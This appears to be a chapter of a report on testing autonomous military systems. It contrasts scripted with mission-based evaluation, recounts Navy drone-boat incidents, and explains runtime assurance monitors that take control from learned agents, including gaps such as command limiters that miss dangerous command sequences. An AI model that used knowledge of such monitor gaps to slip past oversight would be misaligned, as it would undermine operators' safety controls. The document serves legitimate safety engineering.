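*Autonomous Systems Challenges to Test and Evaluation* (Roske, Kohlberg and Wagner, 2012) divides an autonomous system's work into perception, decision-making and execution. It notes that testers have "ground truth" for perception but none for decision-making. On the patrol, the testers know how many boats are in the area because they put them there, so they can check the aircraft's count. They have no equivalent answer for the route. If the script calls for the aircraft to follow the edge of the closed square and it cuts the corner instead, it fails the test, even on a day when its radar reaches far enough to make the shortcut the better route.

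Machine learning has a similar division. In supervised learning, developers train a model on examples with known correct outputs, such as photographs labeled "tank". In reinforcement learning, the model makes a sequence of choices to reach a goal in a changing environment. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a separate guidebook from the same office, notes that reinforcement learning lacks a known correct output for each input. Testers, like developers, therefore can't check each of the model's choices against a known correct answer.

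Researchers working on self-driving cars have met this problem in practice. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that tests based on recorded drives often penalise valid alternatives. For example, if the recorded driver went round a parked van but the software waits for a gap, a test that measures distance from the recorded path will count the wait as an error.

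A script writer could list several acceptable responses instead of one. That works when the options are few, as when a vehicle can only stop or turn left, but the patrol aircraft could fly any of countless diagonals past the closed square. The writer could also script only the limits and pass any flight that stays within them. This tests the limits well, but an aircraft that flew home at once would also pass, so testers also need a measure of fitness that doesn't depend on a particular route.

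### Choices without consequences

A script also fixes in advance what happens after the system responds. In the extreme case, a replay test, the software receives recorded sensor data and proposes an action, but the recording continues unchanged whatever the action is. Engineers call this open-loop testing. In closed-loop testing, the action changes what the system senses next, as it would in the field.

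Gao and colleagues compared how well driving models plan from recorded drives with how well they drive in simulators. Four of their six released models had scores on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark in which a model is given one moment of a recorded drive and plans the next four seconds. On NAVSIM's turns, 86% to 95% of the four models' plans succeeded. When the same models drove through turns themselves, they passed between 9% and 68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. Recorded human drives passed 88% to 100% of the same turns.

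A recorded drive contains only situations that a competent human driver got into. If the software steers slightly wrong, the next frame still shows the car where the human put it, so the software never has to recover from its own mistake. In closed loop, each action changes the next observation and errors accumulate, as *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) explains. In the same paper, Gao and colleagues report that training on recorded drives raised their own model's pass rate in one simulator from 19% to 51%, and further training in closed loop raised it to 76%. When they left out the examples from situations the model had driven itself into, its pass rate fell by 9 to 15 percentage points in each of the three simulators. Much of the skill apparently lies in dealing with the results of one's own choices, which replaying recorded drives doesn't test.

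Replay can hide good decisions as well. Porter and colleagues give the example of a drone that can't identify an object and moves to get a better angle. In a recording, even a sensible move can't improve the view. Replay also hides the trade-off between speed and caution, because the recording sets the pace. In *WorkIng* (2026), which tests driving software in highway work zones, the difference between a more aggressive planner and a more careful one showed up only in closed-loop tests.

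Replay scores give some indication of closed-loop performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight driving methods and finds a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM scores and success in a closed-loop simulator. The sample is small, and some methods ranked differently on the two tests. Methods that gained safety by making less progress ranked highly on replay but lost points in closed loop for driving slowly or running out of time.

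A scripted flight with a real aircraft is less artificial than replay. Even the gust test is a closed loop, because the aircraft responds to the autopilot. But the script still fixes the other events. Suppose a boat is scripted to enter from the east when an aircraft on the expected route should be nearby. After one lap, an aircraft that cut the corner will be about 13 miles further along. The tester can order it back into position, which overrides the decision being tested, or let it continue, which means the expected response no longer applies to the situation. A scripted enemy is also too easy an opponent, because he will never notice and exploit a gap in the patrol.

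### What scripted cases still do well

Many functions of an autonomous aircraft have one right response, and scripts suit them well. If the radio link fails for a set time, the aircraft should start its lost-link procedure. If the operator sends the command to end the flight, it should obey. If the autonomous software is about to cross a boundary, a separate monitor should take control. The team can trigger each function on purpose and check the result against a number, as in the gust test. The results show that the monitor works when the aircraft needs it, but not how often that will happen. Roske and colleagues also found traditional methods adequate for physical performance, such as speed, carrying capacity and energy use.

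Scripts are also good for regression testing, which checks that a software change hasn't broken something. Sparrow and colleagues expect this testing to continue for as long as a system receives updates. A fixed set of cases helps here because the old and new versions run under exactly the same conditions, so any difference in the results must come from the software.

Passing such a check doesn't show that the new version is better. *ContinualDrive* (2026) followed 12 updates to one learned driving planner, and all 12 drove worse than the original in closed loop. Six of the updates passed each of two replay measures, and seven passed at least one, although only three of those seven had declined by more than chance could explain. With another planner, replay caught four updates whose driving had collapsed. A fixed set of cases is therefore useful for warning of a bad update but is a poor basis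 for approving one.

Developers may also tune their software to a list of cases they know. In the turning experiment, models passed an average of 64% of turns in the simulator their developers had used for training or reporting results, and 36% in the other two. The simulators differ in other ways, so tuning may not explain the whole gap, but the risk of tuning is a good reason to keep some cases hidden from developers.

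The argument against scripts is stronger for some kinds of software than for others. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook treats AI that follows hand-written rules as ordinary software that poses no new problems for testers. That is reasonable if the concern is abrupt changes in learned behaviour, although Porter and colleagues warn that a set of rules can also grow too large for anyone to check. But a route planner with hand-written rules still has several good routes to choose from, and its choice affects what it meets next. Scripted tests can fail to show how good its decisions are, even when engineers can read every line of its code.

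Scripted cases therefore still belong in the test programme, because they are a team's best checks on safety functions, physical performance and software updates. They need replacing in one role, as the main evidence that a system will decide well in situations nobody wrote down. Richard and colleagues came to a similar view of AI agents in command and control after reviewing 240 documented testing practices. They found that test results may satisfy the process without justifying conclusions about how a system will behave in the field, but that testers with mature methods could still support narrower claims, such as one about a bounded set of missions.

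## Judging a system by its missions

Mission-based evaluation judges a system by how well and how safely it accomplishes realistic missions, not by whether it gives prescribed responses. Testers of the patrol aircraft would check whether it found the boats, stayed within its limits and landed with enough fuel, rather than whether it turned south at the edge of the closed square. The aircraft could take any permitted route, so testers would not have to specify one beforehand.

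### Realistic tests that still follow a script

A realistic setting doesn't make a test mission-based. A test team could fly the patrol over real sea, with a trained operator and hired fishing boats, and still score the aircraft against a card that specifies its route after 11:00. That would still be a scripted test, like the gust test. A crude simulation that shows boats as dots can be mission-based if the dots react to the aircraft and the score depends on how many the aircraft finds.

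One way to check whether a test is still scripted is to imagine the aircraft doing something sensible that nobody on the team expected. The test is still scripted if this would lower the aircraft's score or if the rest of the test would stop making sense.

Testers can plan some events in a mission-based test, such as closing the corner at 11:00, because an operator might do the same on a real patrol. They leave open how the aircraft responds and what happens afterwards. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems makes a related distinction between live developmental tests, where the team plans and controls what the system encounters on a closed track, and operational tests, where the system takes part in a realistic wargame or training exercise. But an exercise can be scripted too, for example if its organisers have already decided where the enemy will attack and who will win.

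### From the concept of operations to tasks and decisions

The mission comes from the concept of operations. Suppose smugglers cross the patrol area from north to south in boats that can do 20 knots, so the 30-mile crossing takes them 90 minutes. One operator supervises three aircraft, and when an aircraft reports a boat, a naval patrol vessel goes to inspect it. If the aircraft cover every part of the area at least once an hour, they will usually spot a smuggler at least half an hour before he gets across. Hourly coverage is therefore a reasonable search standard, and a tester who started from the radar's specification would have had no reason to choose it.

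The team then splits the mission into tasks and lists the decisions that each one involves:

- Launch and transit: which way to go round other traffic.
- Search: which route to fly, and how to divide time between parts of the area.
- Checking a contact: whether to go closer, and how long to spend on one boat while others go unwatched.
- Reporting: when the evidence is good enough to interrupt the operator.
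- Adapting: what to do when the area changes or the radio link fails.
- Return: when to leave.

This breakdown helps the team find the cause of a bad result. If two smugglers get through, the team can check whether the aircraft searched in the wrong place or found them and reported too late. But a system that does well on each task separately can still do badly on the mission, because the tasks compete for the same fuel and time. If an aircraft circles one boat for 20 minutes to be certain what it is, it checks that contact well but has less fuel and time to search for others.

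### Three kinds of measure

Evaluating a mission requires measures of mission effect, task performance and compliance with limits. Mission effect is what the mission achieved, such as the number of smugglers reported in time for the patrol vessel to intercept them. Task performance is how well the aircraft carried out its tasks, such as how often it looked at each part of the area. Compliance with limits includes staying out of closed airspace and within fuel limits.

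Mission effect, respect for limits and task performance can each mislead when used alone. A good mission effect may be luck. An aircraft can respect every limit by flying straight home without carrying out its mission. The think tank CNAS (2025) notes that technical measures of a system and its modules may not correlate directly with operational performance. Better software might raise the share of boats the radar detects from 90% to 95% without stopping any more smugglers, if the reports still reach the patrol vessel too late.

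It is tempting to combine the measures into one score. Suppose n is the number of smugglers reported in time, m is the number of minutes spent in closed airspace, and the score is

S = 10n − m.

An aircraft can then gain a point by spending nine minutes in the closed square to catch one more smuggler. If artillery is firing through the square, no commander would accept that trade. It is better to make the limits conditions for passing. The aircraft passes only if n ≥ 5, g ≤ 60 and m = 0, where g is the longest time in minutes that any open part of the area goes unseen. Some limits need a tolerance, because a gust may push the aircraft 50 feet below its minimum altitude for two seconds. The team should set that tolerance before the flight, so that the results can't influence it.

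### An evaluation sheet for the patrol

In a hypothetical test, navy crews in six boats play the smugglers. The aircraft's radar has a range of 20 miles in every direction. The closure of the north-east corner at 11:00 is only simulated, so the team can safely let the aircraft fly into it. The table shows the scores for three flights from 11:00 onwards.

| Measure | Standard | Follows the edge | Cuts the corner early | Cuts the corner late |
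|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smugglers reported in time | At least 5 of 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Open area seen at least once an hour | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Longest time any open part goes unseen | 60 minutes | 50 | 46 | 47 |
| Time in closed airspace or outside the patrol area | None | 0 | 0 | 21 minutes |
| Fuel left at landing | At least 30 minutes | 36 | 43 | 39 |
| Operator's time on this aircraft | At most 20 minutes per hour | 7 | 11 | 5 |
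| Result | | Pass | Pass | Fail |

How long an area goes unseen depends on the geometry. On the lap that follows the edge, the aircraft is within 20 miles of the south-west corner for 40 of the 140 miles. It takes 50 minutes to fly the other 100 miles, and nobody watches the corner during that time. The operator's limit comes from the concept of operations, since a person with three aircraft can give each only 20 minutes an hour.

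Both routes pass, even though they differ. The aircraft that cut the corner early caught one more smuggler, but one boat in one mission is far too little evidence that its route was better.

The aircraft that cut the corner late caught every smuggler but still fails, because it crossed the closed square three times, for about seven minutes each time. The team should check whether the closure order reached the aircraft before blaming the route planner.

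The next step is to vary the conditions. Suppose rough seas cut the radar's range to five miles. The lap along the edge now covers only about 54% of the open area and fails. Parallel lanes do better, but the aircraft can sweep only 20 square miles a minute, so it needs 55 minutes to cover all 1,100 square miles, not counting turns. Even a perfect planner might miss the hourly standard. Rough seas would justify relaxing that standard only if they also slowed the smugglers' boats. A commander can learn from the failure that one aircraft isn't enough in that weather.

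The opponent should vary too. A boat at 20 knots covers about 15 miles in the 46 minutes when part of the area goes unseen. A crew that has timed the aircraft's laps could use that gap to cross a corner of the area, so the testers should give the crews a goal and let them work out how to reach it.

### What American policy requires

The American operational testers have a separate manual on these systems, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect in December 2024. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still included it in July 2026, with no change or cancellation. According to DOT&E, the manual applies to new programmes and to older ones when they update their test plans.

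Much of the manual suits mission-based evaluation. Testers must understand the tasks the system and its human users are meant to do, and what might stop them from succeeding. They must measure how often the system performs its tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, and how quickly it responds. They must also assess whether users can predict and interpret its actions, including after it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether they can recognise surprising behaviour and react in time. During the patrol, a tester could occasionally freeze the display and ask the operator where the aircraft will go next.

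The manual also requires testers to define the operational space, meaning the range of conditions in which the system will operate, and to develop a rationale for its performance across that whole range. The sheet above covers one afternoon. To meet this requirement, the team would have to explain why results from a few afternoons also apply in winter, at night or against faster boats.

Test plans must also include accuracy, precision and recall. These depend on counting correct classifications, so they suit the software that recognises boats but not the software that chooses the route.

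The manual's biggest gap is its scope. It concentrates on supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, which leaves out some of the systems that most need mission-based evaluation. The manual isn't entirely consistent about this, since it also tells testers to plan for hallucinations, an error typical of generative AI. DOT&E promised guidebooks with practical examples, but it lost about half its staff in the 2025 cuts.

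### Orange Flag

The Department of Defense guidebook for developmental testers covers mission-based testing in about three pages. It recommends settling the concept of operations and the preferred tactics early enough to shape the design, testing the system alongside both crewed and uncrewed partners, and combining threats. Either a decoy or jamming may be harmless alone, if the aircraft can ask its operator about the decoy or nothing unusual happens during the jamming, but together they could cause a serious mistake.

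The guidebook also lists drawbacks: the people and infrastructure required, extra time for coordination, the difficulty of writing an early concept of operations for fast-changing technology, and threats that testers can't fully simulate. It doesn't quantify them. For more information, it refers readers to Orange Flag, a series of large test events at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

Orange Flag accepts participants from every service, with equipment ranging from early demonstrations to systems in operational testing, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Orange Flag*. It mainly tests whether sensors, weapons and communications from different organisations work together. It concentrates on developmental testing, while a related event, Black Flag, serves operational evaluation, as the defence news site TWZ explained in *Air Force Combines Wargames To Make The Mother Of All Airpower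 Testing*.

Autonomy became one of Orange Flag's focus areas in June 2021. In TWZ's *War Games In California And Florida Linked To Test Massive “Kill Web”*, the event's director described a four-hour test period that was linked with Emerald Flag, a sister event in Florida, for about an hour. One officer managed the tactical control and safety of more than 40 airborne assets, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Test Flag Enterprise integrates autonomy into Orange Flag*. Few test teams could assemble that many aircraft to test a single drone. Four hours is also long enough for an early decision to cause trouble later in the test.

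At the next event, in October 2021, two jet-powered MQ-20 Avenger drones flew autonomously and communicated with each other to coordinate their flights. Overt Defense's *Orange Flag Test Demonstrates Skyborg Unmanned-Unmanned Autonomous Teaming* (2021) lists among the successes that they responded to navigation commands and stayed inside their geofences, the electronic boundaries of the area where they had permission to fly. These results don't measure mission effect, which could be measured by, for example, the number of enemy aircraft that got past the drones. In February 2025, an Avenger returned with government-provided software and flew air-to-air engagements, according to the manufacturer's announcement in ASDNews' *GA-ASI Flies Government Reference Autonomy Stack at Orange Flag* (2025).

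The Air Force Test Center says Orange Flag's objectives leave "enough freedom for participants to achieve desired objectives". The participants are the organisations that bring the equipment, so this description doesn't show how much choice the aircraft had. Orange Flag is therefore better evidence that the Air Force can stage realistic missions than that it scores autonomous decisions by their results.

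Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the type that Search flew, are only now reaching this stage. On 3 December 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported that four of them had left Nevada for the Emerald Flag exercise, where they are due to join crewed fighters in an attack on enemy air power. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, who directs operations for the unit preparing these aircraft for service, expects the exercise to build trust in them. He thinks lessons about trust will be as valuable as technical ones, such as whether the radio works.

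### Faults between systems

Trials with many systems can reveal faults in the connections between them. The US Navy had three such incidents with drone boats in 2025, though some of the causes are clearer than others.

In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, when the boats rejected their inputs and idled. Personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. The Wall Street Journal reported this from the Navy's follow-up report, and Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* quotes the Journal's account. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors added warnings to the report.

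On 23 June, a drone boat in a Californian harbour suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. He declined medical attention. According to a Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a preliminary investigation found that the drone had received an "inadvertent command" that turned on its engine.

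Katrina Manson gives a fuller account in *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). An operator on the dock had accidentally disabled the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. Once in that mode, it had to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was still tied to the towboat.

The 80-metre rule is sensible at sea, and a boat could pass repeated tests of it against passing traffic, but a boat on a short tow rope cannot comply with it. The danger came from the combination of the rule, the rope and a lock that one mistaken message could open. It also arose before the boats were far enough out for the planned use of autonomy, so a team that began its evaluation at the first waypoint would have had no reason to examine it. According to Manson, the boats later got a physical button to block such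 accidental commands and a prominent display of the mode they were in. It remains unclear why the drone turned back towards the towboat.

In July, a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its side and vaulted over its deck. The boats were made by rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. Reuters journalist David Jeans obtained videos of the collision, but its cause is less certain. One unnamed person with direct knowledge told him that the collision and the towing accident both resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both companies declined to comment.

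If that person is right, the fault lay partly in how products from different suppliers worked together, and a test of either product alone could easily have missed it. But Jeans doesn't describe the component tests that the boats had passed, so we can't tell from the accidents how much those tests missed. The accidents are better evidence that a realistic mission for a fleet of drone boats has to cover towing, mass launches and a nearby boat breaking down.

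### Changing plans, unknown enemies and human teams

Testers can't judge a system by its mission until the mission is settled, and the people who will use a new system often work that out only by trying it. Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Jeans that the Navy would need to adapt its tactics as it learned what its boats could and couldn't do. The concept of operations will therefore keep changing during the tests, and each score will apply only to the version of the concept that was tested.

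Some test evidence remains useful when the mission changes. If the air force decides to use the patrol aircraft to find shipwreck survivors instead of smugglers, recordings of the old flights still show how far away the radar detected small boats and whether the aircraft stayed within its limits. They don't show how well it would search for survivors, because it would have chosen different routes under different orders. The team therefore has to fly those missions again. It can reduce this repetition by first testing the parts of the concept that are less likely to change, such as the launch and the return.

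Testers also can't represent every threat. They can't get the enemy's newest jammer, and six navy crews can only guess how smugglers would behave. Scripted tests have the same problem, since somebody has to imagine a threat before writing a case about it. But a single mission score can hide how much the result depended on the opponent. The team should state what the crews knew, such as the patrol area but not the aircraft's lap time. It can then repeat the mission with crews who know both. If the number of smugglers caught drops from five to two, the aircraft needs a less regular route.

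The Department of Defense manual requires testers to combine live systems with simulation when a failure is too dangerous to provoke at sea. But a simulated enemy depends on the same guesses, so simulation makes the test safer without improving testers' knowledge of the enemy.

Finally, the results depend on the operator's skill. Suppose an experienced operator catches five smugglers with the old software and a newcomer catches two, but both catch five with an update. A team that tested only the experienced operator would conclude that the update made no difference. If both operators flew with both versions, the team would see that the new software depends less on the operator's skill. That takes at least four flights instead of two, and in practice many more, because one flight provides little evidence about either the operator or the software.

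This dependence is only partly a source of error, because the air force will field the aircraft and its operators together. But the operators in the test need to resemble the ones who will do the job. An engineer who helped write the route planner will usually know why the aircraft has just turned west, while a sergeant with two weeks' training may not, and may order it back. DOT&E accepts contractors' test data for operational assessments only after validating it as representative.

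## Giving the system leeway during a test

Leeway is the freedom a test gives the system to choose how to do its task, and mission-based evaluation depends on it. But if the test team lets an autonomous aircraft choose its own route, the team won't know where the aircraft will be in ten minutes, and there may be a crewed aircraft or a town in its path.

A plan for testing the patrol aircraft would still fix four things:

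- The task: patrol the area from 10:00 to 14:00 and report any boats.
- The limits: the area, the altitudes, the fuel reserve and any closures.
- The stopping rules: end the run if an outside aircraft comes within five miles, or if the safety pilot on the ground loses the link for ten seconds.
- The data to collect: the aircraft's true position, the position it calculated, every order it received, and the time and cause of every intervention.

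The aircraft chooses its route and timing within set limits, and the people running the test follow separate rules for when to stop it. If an unrelated light aircraft strays into the range, the run has to end even though the patrol aircraft has stayed within its limits. The team should write the stopping rules before the flight, because testers who stop a run whenever they feel uneasy will mostly stop the unusual runs, which they most need to see. Search acknowledges a test pilot's instinct to stop when a machine does something surprising.

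### Four degrees of freedom

A test can leave a lot open or very little. For the patrol aircraft, the range might look like this:

| Degree of leeway | What the team fixes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test point | Starting position, altitude, speed and one manoeuvre | How the aircraft flies the manoeuvre |
| Fixed events, free response | The corner closes at 11:00 and six boats follow set tracks | The aircraft's route and timing |
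| Opponent who reacts | Where the boats start and what their crews want | The aircraft's route and the crews' replies to it |
| Free play | The area, the safety rules and the finishing time | Everything else, including whether anyone tries to cross |

Fixed test points are easy to repeat, so they are the best way to track down a fault. They can still leave the system a choice, such as the direction of the turn that Search's aircraft got wrong.

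Fixed events let testers run two versions of the software through the same scenario, but an enemy on a set track can't exploit the software's mistakes. Public accounts don't always show whether the enemy could react. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* describes a test over the Pacific in December 2025 in which two jet-powered target drones defended patrol stations under the direction of a virtual F/A-18 fighter. The drones responded when two simulated enemy aircraft moved in. It's unclear from the announcement whether the enemy then changed its plan, so the test could belong in either the second or the third row.

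A reacting opponent makes the test more realistic but the results harder to compare, because no two runs are the same. Free play increases both effects, and it may also miss situations the team needs to test. In four hours, perhaps no smuggler will go near the closed corner, and the team will learn nothing about how the aircraft handles it. Most programmes will therefore need several degrees of leeway. They can start with fixed test points, loosen the test as the results allow, and return to a fixed point whenever free play reveals a fault they want to reproduce.

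### Runtime assurance, step by step

To allow much leeway in a live flight, the team needs protection that doesn't depend on predicting the software. Runtime assurance provides it with a simpler, separately checked monitor that takes over when the autonomous software is about to break a limit. Livermore and Leonard (2020), in *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms*, an Air Force handbook, compare the result to a sandbox in which unverified software can operate. Suppose the patrol aircraft is flying straight at the closed square:

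1. The monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and heading many times a second.
2. It checks a switching condition, such as whether the aircraft could still turn away in time if it started now. While the answer is a comfortable yes, the software's commands pass through unchanged.
3. When the margin runs out, the monitor blocks those commands and starts a recovery action that engineers have checked beforehand, such as a level turn away from the square.
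4. Once the aircraft is safe, the monitor returns control to the software or passes it to a pilot.

The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways monitors do the second step. An explicit monitor compares the aircraft's state with a safe region that engineers worked out before the flight. An implicit monitor projects the recovery manoeuvre forward during the flight and checks where it would lead.

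If the monitor returns control as soon as the aircraft is just outside the danger zone, the software may turn straight back towards the square, and the monitor and software will trade control every few seconds. To prevent this, the monitor can take over at 0.7 miles and return control only at two miles. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, call a monitor "latched" if it keeps control until the aircraft meets a set condition. They distinguish latched monitors from those that switch back and forth freely, and from filters that only adjust the software's commands slightly.

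Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, built a monitor that blends the two sets of commands instead of switching between them:

u = (1 − λ) × u_pilot + λ × u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

u_pilot is the command from the pilot or the software, u_backup is the command for the recovery manoeuvre, h is the margin that this manoeuvre would leave, and β sets how sharply the monitor intervenes. If h is in seconds and β is 0.5, the backup has under 1% of the control at a margin of ten seconds, 37% at two seconds and all of it at zero.

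The team tested the monitor in September 2024 on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to fly experimental control software with a crew aboard. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The team counted all 14 as successes, although the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft takes a moment to respond to a command. The flights are good evidence that the monitor can restrain a determined pilot, but because a human flew every test, they don't show how often it would interrupt a learned agent.

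Blending also makes test recordings harder to interpret. Switching leaves a clean break between the software's flying and the monitor's, but a stretch flown at λ = 0.3 reflects both, so the team has to record λ and the original commands along with the track.

### Where to put the boundary

The hardest decision is how early the monitor should act, because acting too early interrupts the behaviour under test and acting too late may leave the aircraft without room to recover.

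Singletary and colleagues use a level 180° turn as their recovery manoeuvre. Its radius is R = V²/(g tan φ), where V is the speed, g is gravity and φ is the angle of bank. The patrol aircraft flies at 120 knots, or 61.7 metres per second. In a 30° bank, the radius is about 670 metres, or 0.36 nautical miles. An aircraft that is heading straight for the square gets closer by that distance before it has turned parallel to the edge. If it also takes four seconds to notice the danger and roll into the turn, it covers another 0.13 miles. It therefore needs about half a mile in still air, and nearly 0.7 miles with a 30-knot wind behind it. (The flight model that Singletary and colleagues used leaves wind out.)

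Suppose the team cautiously sets the monitor to take over whenever the aircraft comes within two miles of the square. The aircraft that cuts the corner early passes 1.4 miles away, on a route that breaks no limit. The monitor would turn it back on every lap, so the team would never find out how well the route works. If the monitor takes over only at 0.3 miles, the aircraft can fly that route, but an aircraft heading straight for the square will get about 0.2 miles inside before it has turned.

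The choice gets easier if the monitor uses direction as well as distance. Singletary and colleagues converted the distance to a boundary into the time before the aircraft would cross it. A monitor that acts 20 seconds before a crossing would not react to the early diagonal, which never meets the square, and would still leave room to recover from a direct approach.

Even a well-designed monitor can interrupt a safe flight. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a comparison of three designs, traces much of this to a common shortcut, in which the monitor checks whether the recovery manoeuvre would be safe instead of whether the software's own plan is safe. For example, the patrol aircraft's planned route may pass through a gap between two closed areas that is too narrow to turn round in. A monitor that requires the aircraft to be able to turn a moment from now will stop it at the entrance, although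 in 30 seconds it would be through the gap with plenty of space. One of the three designs, gatekeeper, tries several later times for switching to the recovery manoeuvre and can let the aircraft through. This requires a good prediction of what the software will do before the switch, which is hard to get for a learned agent.

Livermore and Leonard write that a certified monitor balances free behaviour and safety "perfectly". That is too generous, since their own handbook acknowledges that the line between safe and unsafe is often blurry and hard to draw in advance. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems adds that the monitor uses computing power and must itself be verified. Both documents give a better reason to use a monitor, which is that it lets testers be more aggressive. A team that trusts its monitor can push the software towards conditions where it is likely to fail.

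### A watchdog for the test range

*Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) describes TACE, a system from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory that combines a monitor with simulated opponents. TACE stands for Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments.

One part, the Watchdog, runs on board the aircraft, so it keeps working when the radio link fails. Before the test, the team writes rules about where the aircraft may fly, how close it may come to other vehicles and how steeply it may bank, and chooses a remedy for each, such as circling. If the aircraft breaks a rule, the Watchdog makes the autopilot carry out the remedy. The test director or the range safety officer can add or move a forbidden area during the flight. When the radio link is congested, safety messages such as an emergency stop go ahead of other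 messages, waiting for at most one to finish sending.

Another part, the Stimulator, feeds the aircraft simulated sensor readings so that it reacts to boats or aircraft that aren't there. These synthetic opponents observe the aircraft and respond to it, so a team can test the interaction without any danger of hitting a real boat or aircraft.

The laboratory flew a small drone at the Army's Aberdeen Test Center in scenarios designed to make it break the rules. The drone shared the range with a radio-controlled aircraft and a ground vehicle, and the team checked whether the Watchdog would keep it away from them. Scheidt and colleagues conclude that the Watchdog can prevent actions that range staff consider unsafe, which they call "guaranteed safe testing". They do not report how many attempts they made or how many failed, and the guarantee depends on how the team writes the rules. The Watchdog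 responds when the aircraft breaks a rule, so the rule must take effect well before the real danger to protect people. A jet would need a much larger margin than a small drone because it covers more ground while it recovers.

In 2020, Livermore and Leonard listed TACE among the systems then in use for autonomy tests, and the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook still refers readers to the 2015 paper.

### The XQ-58A and its three layers of protection

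On 25 July 2023, software agents trained by machine learning flew an XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, for the first time. The flight, from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, lasted three hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. The agents had learned by trial and error in simulation, and they controlled the jet's g-force, roll rate and throttle. Agents trained by machine learning had already flown the crewed X-62A, but the Valkyrie had nobody aboard to take the controls.

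Bowers and Thomas, in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, a 2024 presentation, describe the protection around the agents and a hazard analysis that the team carried out before the flight. Bowers worked for the test squadron and Thomas for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The protection had three layers:

- **The aircraft:** its flight computer clipped any command that was too large, and switched the agent off if the jet went outside set speeds or altitudes.
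- **The agent:** its training had taught it to respect the limits, and it switched itself off if it broke one.
- **The test team:** the remote pilot could disable the agent at any time and had to do so at certain limits, and the team had a briefing on what unsafe behaviour to expect.

After a shutdown, an automatic manoeuvre levelled the wings and the nose, held the current speed and handed the jet to the remote pilot. The agent didn't regain control automatically.

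The analysis used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. For each command, they ask how it could cause harm if someone failed to give it, gave it in the wrong situation or at the wrong time, kept it up too long, or stopped it too soon. Then they work out why that might happen.

Bowers and Thomas illustrate this with an autonomous aircraft that abandons a landing when it is almost out of fuel. It has sensed that it is slipping sideways at altitude and concludes that the crosswind on the ground is too strong. The operator can't see this inference and has a report that the wind on the ground is fine, so he asks the aircraft to try again, and it abandons the second landing too. The aircraft could crash even though nothing has broken.

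The team held three sessions on the XQ-58A. The first took four days, including training, and covered only the aircraft. The second took five days and added the AI, and the third took two more days and covered the AI in greater detail. The analysts treated the agent as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the protection around it would be enough. They reported three weaknesses.

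The command limiters checked only the size of each command and kept no record of earlier ones, so they couldn't stop dangerous combinations or sequences. An agent could pull hard with the engine at idle and lose too much speed, or alternate left and right rolls until the jet rocked more and more widely, while keeping every command within its limit. The analysts recommended adding a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres.

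The team also couldn't easily change the speeds and altitudes at which the aircraft switched the agent off, so they could only test the cut-off in flight by approaching the real limits. With adjustable limits, they could have set the minimum altitude thousands of feet higher and safely flown below it. The analysts asked for adjustable limits and for testers to take part earlier in the design.

Finally, the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The display showed when the aircraft was in "autonomy mode", but the agent wasn't always in control in that mode. A pilot might leave the jet alone because he mistakenly thinks the agent is flying it, or take over from an agent that has already switched itself off. The Navy's drone boats later needed a clearer mode display for a similar reason.

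Bowers and Thomas call the three layers "effective but imperfect". The team could make up for some of the gaps with stricter test procedures, but these tend to be heavy-handed, which takes away leeway. Because the aircraft's design was already fixed, some problems got only a temporary patch. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing such an analysis during design and allowing at least five days for it. Their presentation is strong evidence that layers of protection can share gaps that nobody sees when checking each layer alone. It doesn't show how often the gaps would have mattered in flight.

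King reported in *AI-enabled air vehicle accomplishes tactical testing* that by August 2023 the jet was flying against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. According to Aerospace America (2026), the Eglin team went on to intercepts beyond visual range and then to a two-against-two contest in which an F-15E and an F-16 worked with two XQ-58As. The agents had to request permission before each simulated shot. The main aim was to measure a pilot's workload when managing autonomous teammates. The team also recommended ways for the cockpit to show what the autonomy is doing and plans to do, a problem that was still unsolved three years after the first flight.

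### Dogfights in the X-62A

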